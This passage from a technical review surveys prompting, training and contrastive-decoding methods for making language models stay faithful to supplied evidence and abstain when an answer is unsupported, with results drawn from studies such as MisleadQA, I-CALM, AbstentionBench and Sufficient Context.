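| Separate instruction to read the passage | 17.7% | 20.2% |
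| Passage presented as Bob's words, question asks for Bob's opinion | 11.0% | 16.4% |
| Bob's opinion plus the instruction | 9.1% | 15.1% |

Adding "based on the given text" halved the ratio for text-davinci-003, and the prompt about Bob, an invented narrator, lowered it further. Zhou and colleagues reasoned that a factual question usually has one correct answer, which the model can recall, while Bob's opinion depends on what Bob said. With unaltered passages, text-davinci-003's accuracy fell only slightly, from 92.1% with the plain prompt to 90.5% with the combined one.

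Worked examples lowered the ratio even more, but only when they used altered passages and answers to match. With such examples, the combined prompt's ratio for text-davinci-003 fell to 3.0%. Examples with ordinary passages raised the plain prompt's ratio from 35.2% to 53.3%. The model could have answered those examples without reading the passages, so they may have led it to rely less on the passages it was given.

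Another early approach named a source without supplying it. *According to* prompting is named after phrases such as "According to Wikipedia". The best wording in *According to* (2023) was "Respond to this question using only information that can be attributed to Wikipedia". ChatGPT's answers then shared more wording with Wikipedia, and its scores rose by up to 6% on Natural Questions and 2.5% on HotpotQA. *Grounding Large Language Model Generations to Pre-Training Data* (2023), a version of the same study, reports that prompts discouraging the use of Wikipedia reduced both the overlap and the scores. The effect grew with model size. But shared wording doesn't prove that Wikipedia supports a claim, and a model with no passage in its input has no text to check the claim against.

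In *Grounding LLMs to In-prompt Instructions*, Addlesee (2024) tested models on specialist health and finance material that they could not have seen in training. The "Jodie" prompt improved accuracy by as much as 28%, and by 12% on average. This is a useful gain, but accuracy alone doesn't show how a prompt affects responses when the supplied material doesn't contain the answer.

Results on conflicts were less encouraging in the 2026 MisleadQA experiment. When the only passage was false, models chose its answer 75.4% of the time without an instruction not to correct the evidence from outside knowledge. Adding the instruction should have raised that figure, but it fell to 69.4%. The effect varied widely between models, with Gemma 3 12B rising from 77.9% to 93.5% and Qwen3-14B falling from 70.9% to 48.9%.

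The instruction reduced answers from memory only slightly. If we apply Zhou and colleagues' formula to the MisleadQA averages, the memorization ratio fell from about 19% to 17%, compared with a fall from 35% to 9% for text-davinci-003. The newer models already relied less on memory, which left less for the instruction to change. They also had the option to abstain, and abstentions doubled. The different wording could also explain the smaller drop, and we can't separate its effect from the others because MisleadQA did not test the prompt about Bob.

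A model that perfectly follows an instruction to use only the evidence will repeat any errors the evidence contains. Adding a correct passage helps, but it helps more when it comes before the false one. Without the instruction, the MisleadQA models chose the false answer 3.9% of the time when the correct passage came first and 38.1% when the false passage came first. Search systems often put the highest-ranked passage first, so a false passage at the top of the results could lead to many false answers.

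The instruction required the models to abstain whenever the two passages conflicted. Gemma 3 12B did so 99.4% of the time and Qwen3-32B only 7.2%. On average, the share of wrong answers fell by 8 percentage points and the share of correct ones by 35. Assuming the models' other answers didn't change, they withheld 37% of their errors and 45% of their correct answers, which gives a targeting score J of about −0.08. Someone who wants a warning about conflicting documents may accept this, but the remaining answers were slightly less reliable than before.

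### When the passage does not contain the answer

Missing evidence is easiest to notice when there is no passage at all. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) used 100 questions derived from TruthfulQA, a collection about common misconceptions, and supplied no evidence. Without an instruction to abstain, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 never did. With one, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained on all 100 questions and GPT-3.5 on 62. But every question called for abstention, so a model that always abstained, whatever the question, would have had a perfect score.

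Adlakha and colleagues tested a harder case, in which the model was given an irrelevant passage. They took the passage from below the thousandth place in the search results, so a question about a Tom Cruise film might come with a passage about an unrelated Korean film. Li, Tang and Yang made the task harder still by taking ambiguous questions, with a passage for each reading, and swapping the passages between readings. A question about the theory of the photoelectric effect in 1905 might then come with a passage about the effect's discovery in 1887. They produced 3,320 answerable and 3,320 unanswerable questions. Their prompt banned outside knowledge and asked for "Not Provided" when the passage was insufficient.

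The table shows how often models abstained when told to do so if the answer was missing. The results from Adlakha and colleagues are for Natural Questions.

| Study | Model | Abstained, answer missing | Abstained, answer present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adlakha and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 98.4% | 47.4% |
| | Llama 2 7B | 97.8% | 57.8% |
| | Flan-T5 | 92.0% | 24.8% |
| | Alpaca | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Li, Tang and Yang | GPT-4 | 83.6% | 16.0% |
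| | Gemma 2 9B | 74.1% | 10.0% |
| | Mistral 7B | 63.0% | 9.8% |
| | Llama 2 7B | 58.3% | 12.2% |

Llama 2, which was tested in both studies, abstained more often on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, by 40 points in the first study and 46 in the second. It was therefore about equally good at telling the two kinds of question apart, and differed mainly in how readily it abstained on everything. Its results on unanswerable questions alone would make it look excellent at abstaining in one study and mediocre in the other. The studies used different questions and wordings, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it resembles the effect of safety prompts, which made models more likely to refuse without making them any better at separating harmful from harmless questions.

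Li and colleagues concluded that models often fail to report gaps in their evidence even when told to. Small models did worst. Gemma 3 abstained on 2.8% of the unanswerable questions at 1 billion parameters, 38.7% at 4 billion and 57.4% at 12 billion. All three sizes answered more than 80% of the answerable questions correctly, so the small ones could find answers in the passages but rarely detected when information was missing. GPT-4o, the best model without special training, still answered about one in seven of the unanswerable questions.

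The prompts from 2023 also worked unevenly on these near misses. Zhou and colleagues used 113 multiple-choice questions about recent news, paired some with retrieved passages that lacked the answer, and added "I don't know" to the options. With the combined prompt, text-davinci-003 abstained on 87.8% of the unanswerable questions, up from 30.6%, and still got every answerable question right. Llama 2's abstentions rose only from 14.3% to 36.7%. Adding three worked examples raised Llama 2's abstentions to 91.8%, but it then got 43.5% of the answerable questions right, compared with 88.7% without the examples.

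When Li and colleagues tried context-faithful prompting on Llama 2, it had the opposite effect, lowering abstention on unanswerable questions from 58.3% to 47.6%. Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 79.3% to 87.4%. Their standard prompt already told the model to abstain when necessary, and the new wording apparently made it more likely to answer, whether or not the question was answerable.

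In MisleadQA, the instruction worked well on near misses, raising abstention from 12.2% to 77.9%. Most of the remaining errors came from one model, OLMo-2-13B, which still chose the misleading passage's answer 62.6% of the time. For the other five models, the average rate fell from 20.6% to about 5.5%.

Correct answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0% in the same test. The instruction was supposed to remove these answers, because they came from the models' memory and the passage did not support them. This would suit a lawyer who needs every statement to come from the case file, but someone who just wants to know California's minimum wage in 2015 would be worse off, because the instruction removed 88% of the correct answers and only about half of the wrong ones. That proportion would be less extreme on ordinary questions, since Wang and colleagues chose ones that each model could answer unaided.

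Part of the difficulty is recognizing that a passage is about the wrong case. Wang and colleagues asked the models separately whether each near-miss passage applied to the question. The models correctly answered no in only 62.4% of cases, although the passage stated its year, place or entity. Even when a model got this right, it chose the misleading answer 20.3% of the time when the prompt lacked the instruction. An instruction may help a model act on a mismatch it can already recognize, but it can't do much about one the model misses.

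### Passages from search results

Retrieved passages are messier than those in controlled tests, because they may contain only part of the answer or leave an ambiguity unresolved. *Sufficient Context* sorted passages by whether they allow a plausible answer to the question, true or not. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say what country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. A system can apply this definition without knowing the correct answer, so it can check passages before replying to a user.

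People labelled 115 difficult pairs of questions and passages by whether the passage was sufficient to answer the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro was given the definition of sufficiency and one example, and its labels matched theirs 93% of the time, so the researchers used it to label larger collections. It labelled the passages sufficient for 77.4% of the questions in FreshQA, whose sources people had selected by hand, but for only 44.6% in Musique, whose questions require linking several facts.

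The models had to answer "using only the provided search results (some of which might be irrelevant)". The prompt did not explicitly permit them to abstain. These are the results on the 115 hand-labelled pairs:

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: wrong | Sufficient: abstained | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: wrong | Insufficient: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 14.3% | 1.6% | 9.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
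| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 12.7% | 4.8% | 23.1% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 3.2% | 11.1% | 9.6% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 17.5% | 4.8% | 7.7% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 25.4% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

There were only 63 pairs with sufficient passages and 52 without, so a single answer changes a percentage by almost two points, but the overall pattern is still clear. Better search would not remove all the errors, because most of the models were wrong on more than a tenth of the questions even when the passage was sufficient. When the passage was insufficient, they abstained at least half the time, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the lowest error rate with sufficient passages, was wrong more than ten times as often.

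In the larger collections, leading models correctly answered 35–62% of the questions whose passages were insufficient. Some were yes/no questions that a model could get right by guessing. In others, the passage supplied one fact and the model supplied another from its training, or the model guessed the intended meaning of an ambiguous question. Some cases were labelling errors. A system that abstained whenever the passage was insufficient would therefore lose many correct answers.

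The study's selective method tries to keep the answers that are probably right. A smaller model, FLAMe, first labels the passage as sufficient or insufficient. The answering model also rates its confidence, which Gemini and GPT do by giving their two most likely answers with a probability for each. A logistic regression, a simple statistical formula fitted to earlier results, uses the label and the confidence to estimate the risk that the answer is wrong. The system abstains if that risk is above a threshold, which its operator can adjust.

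Compared with using confidence alone, the method improved the share of correct answers among those given by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma. The gain was more than 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotpotQA when it answered about 70% of the questions. Gemma 2 27B gained more than 10% on HotpotQA at its most selective settings but nothing on Musique, where most of its answers were wrong. The prompt stayed in place, so these gains are in addition to any from the prompt. The method can make a model abstain on a doubtful question without changing how it writes its other answers.

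### Training models to follow the passage

Because wording has a limited and uneven effect, researchers have also tried to make the model itself more faithful to the supplied text. *Context-DPO* (2024) uses pairs of responses to passages with altered facts, and trains a model to favour the response that follows the passage over the one that follows the real facts. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, rewarding good responses to artificial questions. Some of the passages for these questions contain altered facts, and others contain inconsistencies or require reasoning. Context-aware decoding instead changes how the model chooses words, by comparing its predictions with and without the passage.

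*Sufficient Context* reports an attempt to teach Mistral 7B to abstain by training it on 2,000 questions from Musique. The researchers replaced a fifth of the answers with "I don't know", choosing questions with insufficient passages. After training, abstentions fell from 11.8% to 2.2% and wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%, even though the prompt invited the model to say "I don't know" both before and after. The researchers noted that training was unstable, so other settings might have worked better.

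Li and colleagues ran into a similar problem with Llama 2. They first trained it to classify passages as sufficient or insufficient. Abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 58.3% to 84.4%, but accuracy on answerable ones fell from 79.3% to 52.4%. To restore accuracy, they trained the model on ordinary questions from HotpotQA. Accuracy recovered to 77.0%, but abstention fell to 20.9%. All the new questions had answers, so the instruction to reply "Not Provided" never applied, and Li and colleagues suggest that the model learned to ignore it.

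Their method, US-Tuning, replaces that second stage. It adds instructions that visibly change each answer, such as a required length or tense, and GPT-4 rewrites the training answers until they satisfy every instruction. This is meant to teach the model to attend to all the instructions in a prompt. After this training, Llama 2 abstained on 93.0% of the unanswerable questions and correctly answered 79.7% of the answerable ones. Context-DPO reached 69.6% and 77.7% on the same test.

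US-Tuning also reduced wrong answers to answerable questions from 8.5% to 1.4%, while abstentions on them rose from 12.2% to 18.9%. The trade-off was worse for Gemma 3 12B, a newer model that had started out more accurate. Its abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose from 57.4% to 79.9%, but its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 94.2% to 84.7%.

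## Instructions to admit not knowing

When a question comes without a document, a model may be unable to answer it because the model never learned the answer, or because the question leaves out necessary information, such as the rate when it asks for the cost of a phone call. An instruction to admit not knowing works quite differently in the two cases, because missing information can be detected by reading the question, while a gap in what the model learned cannot.

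### A plain "I don't know"

Zong and colleagues tested such instructions on PopQA, a collection of 14,267 short factual questions with checkable answers. Many of the questions are about little-known subjects. The plain version of the instruction was "If you truly don't know, first say 'I don't know.'" For comparison, they also asked for answers without the instruction. The table shows the results as outcomes per 100 questions.

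| Model | Prompt | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | No instruction | 45.3 | 51.7 | 3.0 |
| | "I don't know" | 22.6 | 6.4 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | No instruction | 55.5 | 44.4 | 0.1 |
| | "I don't know" | 47.5 | 22.9 | 29.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | No instruction | 30.5 | 65.8 | 3.7 |
| | "I don't know" | 0.2 | 0.0 | 99.8 |

GPT-5 mini's error rate among answers fell from 53% to 22%, but the share of questions it answered fell from 97% to 29%. It avoided two errors for each right answer it lost, compared with about 1.1 if it had withheld answers at random. It was therefore more likely to withhold wrong answers than right ones, but it still lost half of its right answers. Gemini's error rate among answers fell less, from 44% to 33%, but it still answered 70% of questions. It avoided 2.7 errors per right answer lost, compared with 0.8 for random withholding.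 Llama stopped answering almost entirely, and it avoided 2.2 errors per right answer lost, the same as random withholding.

The same sentence made one model useless, one very cautious and one moderately cautious. It doesn't specify how sure a model must be to "truly" know something, and each model evidently has its own default.

The prompt also asked models to follow any "I don't know" with a best guess in the same response. Zong and colleagues used these guesses to measure what the models had withheld, but this let a model abstain and still give its answer. Models might abstain less often if they could not add a guess.

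(An appendix lists GPT-5 mini under the identifier "openai/gpt-5.5", which would be a different model. Its weak results on a harder test, described below, suggest that the small model is the right one. All three are in any case well behind the best current models.)

### Confidence, payoffs and principles

Zong and colleagues' own prompt, I-CALM, adds three things to the plain instruction, modelled on what a careful person might consider before speaking: whether they know enough, what happens if they are wrong, and whether it would be responsible to state the claim as fact.

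The first addition is a request for a confidence score between 0 and 1 with each answer. The second is an announced scoring rule: 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". No one awards the points, and the model's weights don't change. The third is a list of five principles in the system prompt, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence" and "Treat all topics with respect and humility". The list is based on a view in philosophy, associated with Timothy Williamson, that one should assert only what one knows.

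The main baseline for I-CALM was a simple confidence cutoff. The model gave an answer and a confidence score in response to a prompt that didn't mention payoffs or principles. A program then ranked the answers by confidence and withheld the lowest until coverage matched I-CALM's. Matching coverage makes the comparison fair, because neither method can look better just by answering fewer questions. The figures are again per 100 questions, except for the targeting score J.

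| Model | Method | Right | Wrong | Withheld | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Cutoff | 38.2 | 18.2 | 43.6 | 0.48 |
| | I-CALM | 36.4 | 20.0 | 43.6 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Cutoff | 47.3 | 23.3 | 29.4 | 0.33 |
| | I-CALM | 47.9 | 22.7 | 29.4 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3 8B | Cutoff | 19.2 | 25.5 | 55.3 | 0.28 |
| | I-CALM | 21.7 | 23.0 | 55.3 | 0.49 |

Llama had declined to answer almost every question. I-CALM got it to answer more, and produced 2.5 more right answers per 100 questions than the cutoff. With Gemini, I-CALM performed nearly the same as both the cutoff and the plain instruction. With GPT-5 mini, the cutoff did better. Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improved J by an average of 28.7% over the strongest rival at the same coverage. This average includes a loss of 8% for GPT-5 mini and gains of 16% for Gemini and 78% for Llama, the weakest of the three models.

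J also overstates the benefit of I-CALM here. It depends on both the model's answers and the guesses it makes after abstaining. J counts an abstention as a success when the withheld guess is wrong, so worse guesses raise the score, and Llama's guesses were worse under I-CALM. Counting both answers and guesses, Llama was right on 30% of all questions in the cutoff test and 27% with I-CALM. If we keep I-CALM's answers but assume that Llama could have got the same 30% right, J is about 0.39 instead of 0.49. The same adjustment also removes about half of the gain for Gemini.

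The cutoff probably worked best with GPT-5 mini because its confidence scores were more informative. In the cutoff test, its stated confidence typically differed from its actual accuracy by 20 percentage points, compared with 33 for Gemini and 56 for Llama. This is not a complete explanation, because a cutoff needs only the order of the scores to be right. But when a model gives nearly every answer a high score, the program has little basis for sorting them.

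With GPT-5 mini, I-CALM gives about 14 more right answers and 14 more wrong ones per 100 questions than the plain instruction. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, the plain instruction is the better choice, despite its low coverage. Zong and colleagues describe the over-abstention of plain prompting as severe, which is fair for Llama, but for GPT-5 mini that judgment depends on how much harm errors do.

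### What each addition does

Zong and colleagues removed the three additions one at a time from GPT-5 mini's prompt to separate their effects. The counts per 100 questions below are approximate because some of the published rates have only two digits.

| Version | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Error rate among answers | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 44 | 36% | 0.44 |
| Without payoffs | 43 | 33 | 24 | 43% | 0.33 |
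| Without confidence | 18 | 7 | 75 | 26% | 0.30 |
| Without principles | 40 | 29 | 31 | 42% | 0.38 |

The payoffs and the principles both made the model more cautious, and each prevented about two errors for every right answer lost. The request for confidence made the model less cautious. Without that request, coverage fell to 25%, close to the 29% with the plain instruction.

This seems odd at first because the prompt has the model write its answer before the confidence score, so the score can't influence the answer. GPT-5 mini was also running at its minimum reasoning setting. The request alone must have made it readier to answer. A model may be less likely to say "I don't know" when it can attach a low score to a doubtful answer. If so, asking for confidence helps most when a person or program uses the scores.

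Under the announced payoffs, a model should answer only when it is more than 70% likely to be right, according to the formula given earlier, (k + c)/(1 + k). A model that followed this rule accurately would get more than 70% of its answers right. GPT-5 mini got 64.5% right, Gemini 67.8% and Llama 48.5%.

We can also score the models by the points the prompt promised. With I-CALM, GPT-5 mini earned 0.34 points per question, Gemini 0.37 and Llama 0.21. Each could have earned 0.40 by answering "I don't know" to every question. GPT-5 mini earned 0.45 under the plain instruction, which doesn't mention points.

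Changing the payoffs confirms that the models weren't working out expected scores. Zong and colleagues raised the reward for "I don't know" from 0.2 to 0.8 and kept the other payoffs fixed. This raises the confidence needed to justify an answer from 60% to 90%, so coverage should have dropped, but GPT-5 mini's rose from 58.9% to 60.5%. When they set the penalty for a wrong answer to 100 points, the model should have answered only when it was more than 99% sure, but it withheld 47% of its errors, about the same as with a penalty of 1. A reward of 40 points for abstaining raised the share of errors withheld to 78%. But the model still gave 68% of its correct answers, even though abstaining would always have scored more.

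Mentioning a reward for abstention therefore seems to work as a hint that abstaining is acceptable, and the size of the reward matters only when it is absurd. Kumaran and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4o responded to a confidence threshold but didn't apply it literally. This is a problem for Kalai and colleagues' proposal to state the penalty in each question. Developers who use payoffs in a prompt have to measure the effect because they can't calculate it in advance.

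For Gemini and Llama, adding the principles raised J more than adding the reward for abstention did. Adding the reward to a prompt that already had confidence and the other two payoffs raised Gemini's J from 0.216 to 0.224, and adding the principles then raised it to 0.38. Llama's J rose from 0.08 to 0.24 with the reward, then to 0.49 with the principles.

Zong and colleagues also tested each principle alone on GPT-5 mini. The ban on assumptions without evidence had the largest effect, lowering the error rate among answers from 41.8% to 36.5%, almost as far as all five principles together (35.5%). But it also made the guesses worse, and the error rate over all questions, guesses included, rose from 55.5% to 61.4%. The other principles also had an effect, even those not obviously about whether to answer. For example, "Honor reason, clarity, and understanding" lowered the error rate among answers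 to 38.3%. Zong and colleagues conclude that the content of the principles matters, not just the addition of more instructions. The differences between principles support this, but a stronger test would have included an equally solemn text on an unrelated subject.

### Better selection, not more knowledge

Counting guesses as well as answers, GPT-5 mini was wrong on 52% to 55% of the PopQA questions, whether it was given the bare question, the plain instruction, the cutoff or the full I-CALM prompt. The prompts changed which answers it gave and which it withheld, but they didn't add to its knowledge. We should expect this, since neither promising points nor appealing to honesty gives the model any facts.

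On TriviaQA, a collection of easier trivia questions, Llama's error rate among answers fell from 43.4% with the bare question to 28.7% with a prompt that asked for confidence and stated the payoffs for right and wrong answers. Llama answered 99.5% of the questions with that prompt, so abstention explains almost none of the drop. The answers must have improved or become easier for the grading program to match.

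How much selection can achieve depends on how much the model knows. Gemini was wrong on only 7.8% of its TriviaQA answers to begin with, and on 8.0% with I-CALM. SimpleQA Verified, by contrast, consists of 1,000 questions chosen because models tend to get them wrong. GPT-5 mini got 13 in 100 right without an instruction. The plain instruction cut its wrong answers from 87 to 13 per 100 questions, but only 3 right answers remained, so 82% of the answers it still gave were wrong. Measuring only errors per question would miss this. With I-CALM, the model answered 74% of the questions, and the error rate among its answers stayed at 87%. With the cutoff, that rate was 85%.

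The full I-CALM prompt produced a higher J than versions that left out the principles or the reward for abstaining in 14 of 15 combinations of five models and three question sets. The exception was GPT-4o mini on SimpleQA Verified, where adding the principles raised the share of errors withheld from 35% to 45% but lowered the share of correct answers kept from 83% to 67%.

None of these prompts lets a developer guarantee a particular error rate, but Zong and colleagues show how to set a confidence cutoff that does so under certain conditions. They take a sample of questions with known answers and try 101 cutoffs, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. For each cutoff, they count the answers that pass and the errors among them, then calculate an upper limit on the true error rate. They choose the cutoff that lets the most answers through while keeping this limit below the target error rate. The limits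 account for having tried 101 cutoffs, so there is at most a 5% chance that any limit is too low. If 1,000 answers pass and 80 are wrong, for example, the observed error rate is 8% but the limit is about 11%. The guarantee holds only if later questions resemble the sample. If no cutoff meets the target, the system withholds every answer. Developers can also use this method with I-CALM's confidence scores.

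### Questions nobody could answer

While the PopQA experiments tested whether models recognize the limits of their own knowledge, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether they recognize faults in the question. Its 20 datasets contain over 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. Some questions have no known answer, like which country will host the 2050 Olympics. Others rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, ask about events after the model's training, or leave out something essential. The researchers made questions of the last kind by deleting everything before the final question in problems from well-known math and science tests.

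One question was "How many bolts in total does it take?" The reasoning model s1.1 identified that it needed more context, but then treated the question as being about the Golden Gate Bridge and answered 1,000,000.

The main measure was recall, which is how often a model abstains when it should. Qwen2.5 32B had the highest average recall of the 20 models, at 71%. GPT-4o had 69% and Llama 3.1 8B had 66%. Llama 3.1 405B, which is 50 times as large as the 8B model, had only 68%. Training models to reason at length lowered recall. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B had 46% and s1.1 had 43%, while the models they were built from had 66% and 71%. Letting s1.1 reason for longer generally made its answers to sound math and science questions more accurate, but it didn't improve abstention on faulty ones and sometimes reduced it.

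Kirichenko and colleagues then tried a long system prompt. They instructed models to respond "I don't know" rather than "provide a guess" when there was too little evidence to answer, and to ask for clarification when a question was nonsensical, underspecified or based on a wrong assumption. For multiple-choice questions, they told models to pick an option only if the question gave enough information. With this prompt, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained on more of the questions that called for it (higher recall), without a significant loss of precision (the share of abstentions that were appropriate).

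This result may look a little better than it is, partly because precision is not very sensitive to needless abstention. Suppose a model faces 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions, and a prompt raises its correct abstentions from 60 to 80 and its needless ones from 3 to 8. Precision falls only from 95% to 91%, although the model now declines more than twice as many questions it should have answered.

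The other feature is a broader definition of abstention than the one used here. The grader, a small Llama model that agreed with human labels 88% of the time, counted caveats and partial answers as abstentions. For questions about recent events, it also counted approximate answers with a disclaimer about the model's training date. The system prompt included such a date, which models could mention where relevant, so some of the improvement could be added disclaimers.

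Kirichenko and colleagues consider the prompt useful in practice but doubt that it fixes models' underlying inability to reason about uncertainty. In the bolts example, however, the model noticed what was missing and answered anyway, which suggests that at least some failures have a different cause.

Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, measured how often a model notices that a question is unanswerable but answers it anyway. One of their questions asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call when the rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but doesn't give the initial rate. On 404 unanswerable questions, the reasoning model Qwen3-4B pointed out the problem in its written reasoning nearly four out of five times, but still gave an unsupported answer in 42.7% of those cases.

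If a model has already detected that information is missing, an instruction only needs to get it to abstain. Li and Gu's two-sentence prompt told the model to answer if the given information was sufficient, and continued, "If it is unanswerable from the given information, abstain." They tested it on 404 unanswerable and 340 answerable questions.

| Model | Prompt | Abstained, unanswerable | Correct, answerable | Abstained, answerable |
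|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 53.5% | 84.7% | 0.3% |
| | Two sentences | 69.6% | 82.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| | Two sentences | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 47.8% | 92.1% | 0.0% |
| | Two sentences | 78.7% | 90.0% | 0.0% |

This is a far better trade-off than any in the PopQA results. The two larger models failed to abstain on about half as many unanswerable questions as before, and none of the three lost more than 2.1 points of accuracy on the answerable ones. The prompt also saved time on unanswerable questions, where Qwen3-4B's average output fell from about 4,500 tokens to 1,650 because it no longer kept looking for a missing number.

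More than half of the test questions were unanswerable, surely a larger share than most users ask. But the prompt would still be worthwhile if the share were much smaller. If a correct answer and a justified abstention count equally, the gain outweighs the loss once about 1% of questions are unanswerable for Qwen3-4B, 6% for Qwen3-8B and 12% for Qwen3-1.7B.

Li and Gu's prompt did little harm, probably mainly because the gap in these questions is visible. Its wording may also have helped. It instructs the model to answer when it can and abstain when it can't, while the plain instruction in the PopQA test covers only abstaining. Testing both wordings on the same questions would show how much this difference matters.

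With the prompt, the models still answered about a quarter of the unanswerable questions. Li and Gu reduced this further by training the models to behave without the prompt as they did with it. They had a model answer the payphone question 32 times, compared its word probabilities at each step with those of a frozen copy that had been given the two-sentence prompt, and adjusted the model towards the copy. After ten rounds on this one question, Qwen3-4B abstained on 86.1% of the unanswerable test questions without the prompt. When its reasoning identified a problem, it gave an unsupported answer only 4.5% of the time. The benefit disappeared when Li and Gu put the missing rate back into the payphone question and repeated the training, so the improvement came from the missing rate and not from the extra training.

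Measurements of the model's activations support the idea that the training changed its responses but not its ability to detect unanswerable questions. A simple classifier applied to the original model's activations separated answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly, and it worked just as well on the trained model. Lavi and colleagues found a similar signal of answerability for questions about passages.

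Training reduced performance on answerable questions more than the prompt did. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on these questions fell to 87.1%, and it abstained on 3.2% of them. Training gives better overall results than the prompt alone only if at least 22% of questions are unanswerable for Qwen3-4B, or 11% for Qwen3-8B. The smallest model did worse after training than with the prompt, abstaining on 64.1% of the unanswerable questions. Li and Gu also point out that the method relies on a model that already responds to the instruction, and that it may not help with false facts that the model shows no internal sign of doubting.

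### Invented details in medical cases

A question can also contain a specific falsehood that looks like ordinary information. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) gave several models short clinical cases containing fabricated details. They counted a case as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the fabricated detail. A model should instead question the detail, or at least not build on it.

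Omar and colleagues then added a mitigating prompt, which HIT Consultant (2025), a health technology news site, describes as a one-line warning. The average hallucination rate across all the models fell from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o did best, falling from 53% to 23%. The overall range they give, 50% to 82%, must be for the models without the warning, since GPT-4o's rate with it was far lower. Setting the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, made no significant difference, perhaps because the models' most likely response was already to accept the detail.

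The warning prevented a third of the errors on average and more than half of GPT-4o's. That is a substantial effect for one line of text, but a clinician could hardly rely on a system that still accepts an invented finding in almost one in four cases. The error rate also covers only cases that contain a fabrication. The warning might lead a model to classify genuine but rare findings as false, and measuring that would require the same cases without the fabrication.

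A newer test includes both kinds of question. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, gave five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which name something that does not exist, so any substantive elaboration on those 45 is unsupported. They wanted to find out whether the number of unsupported claims tracks the risk to patients, so they also graded each claim by severity. A made-up reference wastes a clinician's time, while a made-up treatment protocol might be used on a patient. They did not set out to test a warning, but the same grading would be useful for judging a prompt, because a warning that removed mostly invented references could halve the hallucination rate and leave patients no safer.

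## Decoding by contrasting two predictions

Contrastive decoding changes the next-token probabilities after the model has computed them, whereas an instruction changes the model's input. At each step, the method compares two predictions of the next token. The main branch predicts from the full input, and the reference branch predicts from a deliberately weakened version, for example one without the passage. Contrastive decoding favors tokens that are much more likely in the main branch, because the passage probably made them so. If a token is equally likely in both branches, the model would have written it even without the passage.

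### The algorithm

Each new token takes five steps:

1. Run the main branch to get a probability p(w) for every token w in the vocabulary.
2. Run the reference branch, with the same answer so far, to get a probability q(w).
3. Score every token: score(w) = (1 + α) log p(w) − α log q(w).
4. Bar every token for which p(w) is less than a fraction β of the main branch's highest probability.
5. Choose from the remaining tokens by greedy decoding or sampling, using these scores in place of the model's own.

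Both branches then continue from the chosen token. The score equals log p(w) + α[log p(w) − log q(w)], where α, the contrast strength, sets how much of the difference between the branches to add. When α = 0, this is ordinary decoding. If the branches agree completely, the contrast has no effect at any α. Many papers use the raw scores z instead of log probabilities, which leads to the same choices.

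Step 4 is the plausibility filter, also called the adaptive plausibility constraint. An invented example with α = 1 and β = 0.1 shows why it is needed.

| Token | Main branch | Reference branch | Score | Passes the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | −0.88 | yes |
| B | 30% | 10% | −0.11 | yes |
| C | 2% | 0.01% | 1.39 | no |

Ordinary greedy decoding would choose A. The contrast puts B ahead of A at any α above about 0.4, because A is even more likely in the reference branch, while the full input makes B three times as likely. C would beat both, because its 2% in the main branch is 200 times its 0.01% in the reference branch. The filter excludes C by requiring at least 5% in the main branch, a tenth of A's 50%. If the main branch gave one token 95%, no other token could pass, and the contrast would have no effect.

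The filter changes sampling even without the contrast. If only A and B pass, the model draws A 62.5% of the time instead of 50%. With the contrast, it draws A 32% of the time and B 68%. The factor 1 + α also exaggerates differences within the main branch, much as a lower temperature does. A comparison with ordinary sampling therefore measures both side effects along with the contrast, which is the main issue in a dispute over the results for images.

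### Choosing a reference

The original method, *Contrastive Decoding* (2022), scored each token by log p(w) − log q(w), where p came from a large "expert" model and q from a weaker "amateur". *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (2022) gives GPT2-XL and GPT2-Small as a typical pair. The method was meant to improve open-ended text, such as story continuations, where the model had no separate evidence to follow. Its score ranks tokens as the general formula does when α is very large, so only the filter excludes tokens that have low probability under the expert.

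Later methods usually take both predictions from the same model and weaken one of them.

| Method | Reference branch |
|---|---|
| Original contrastive decoding | A smaller model |
| Context-aware decoding | The same model without the passage |
| DoLa | Predictions from the model's earlier layers |
| Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) | The same model with a noisy image |
| M3ID | The same model without the image |
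| Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) | The same model with a misleading instruction |
| Self-introspective decoding (SID) | The same model with only the least informative parts of the image |

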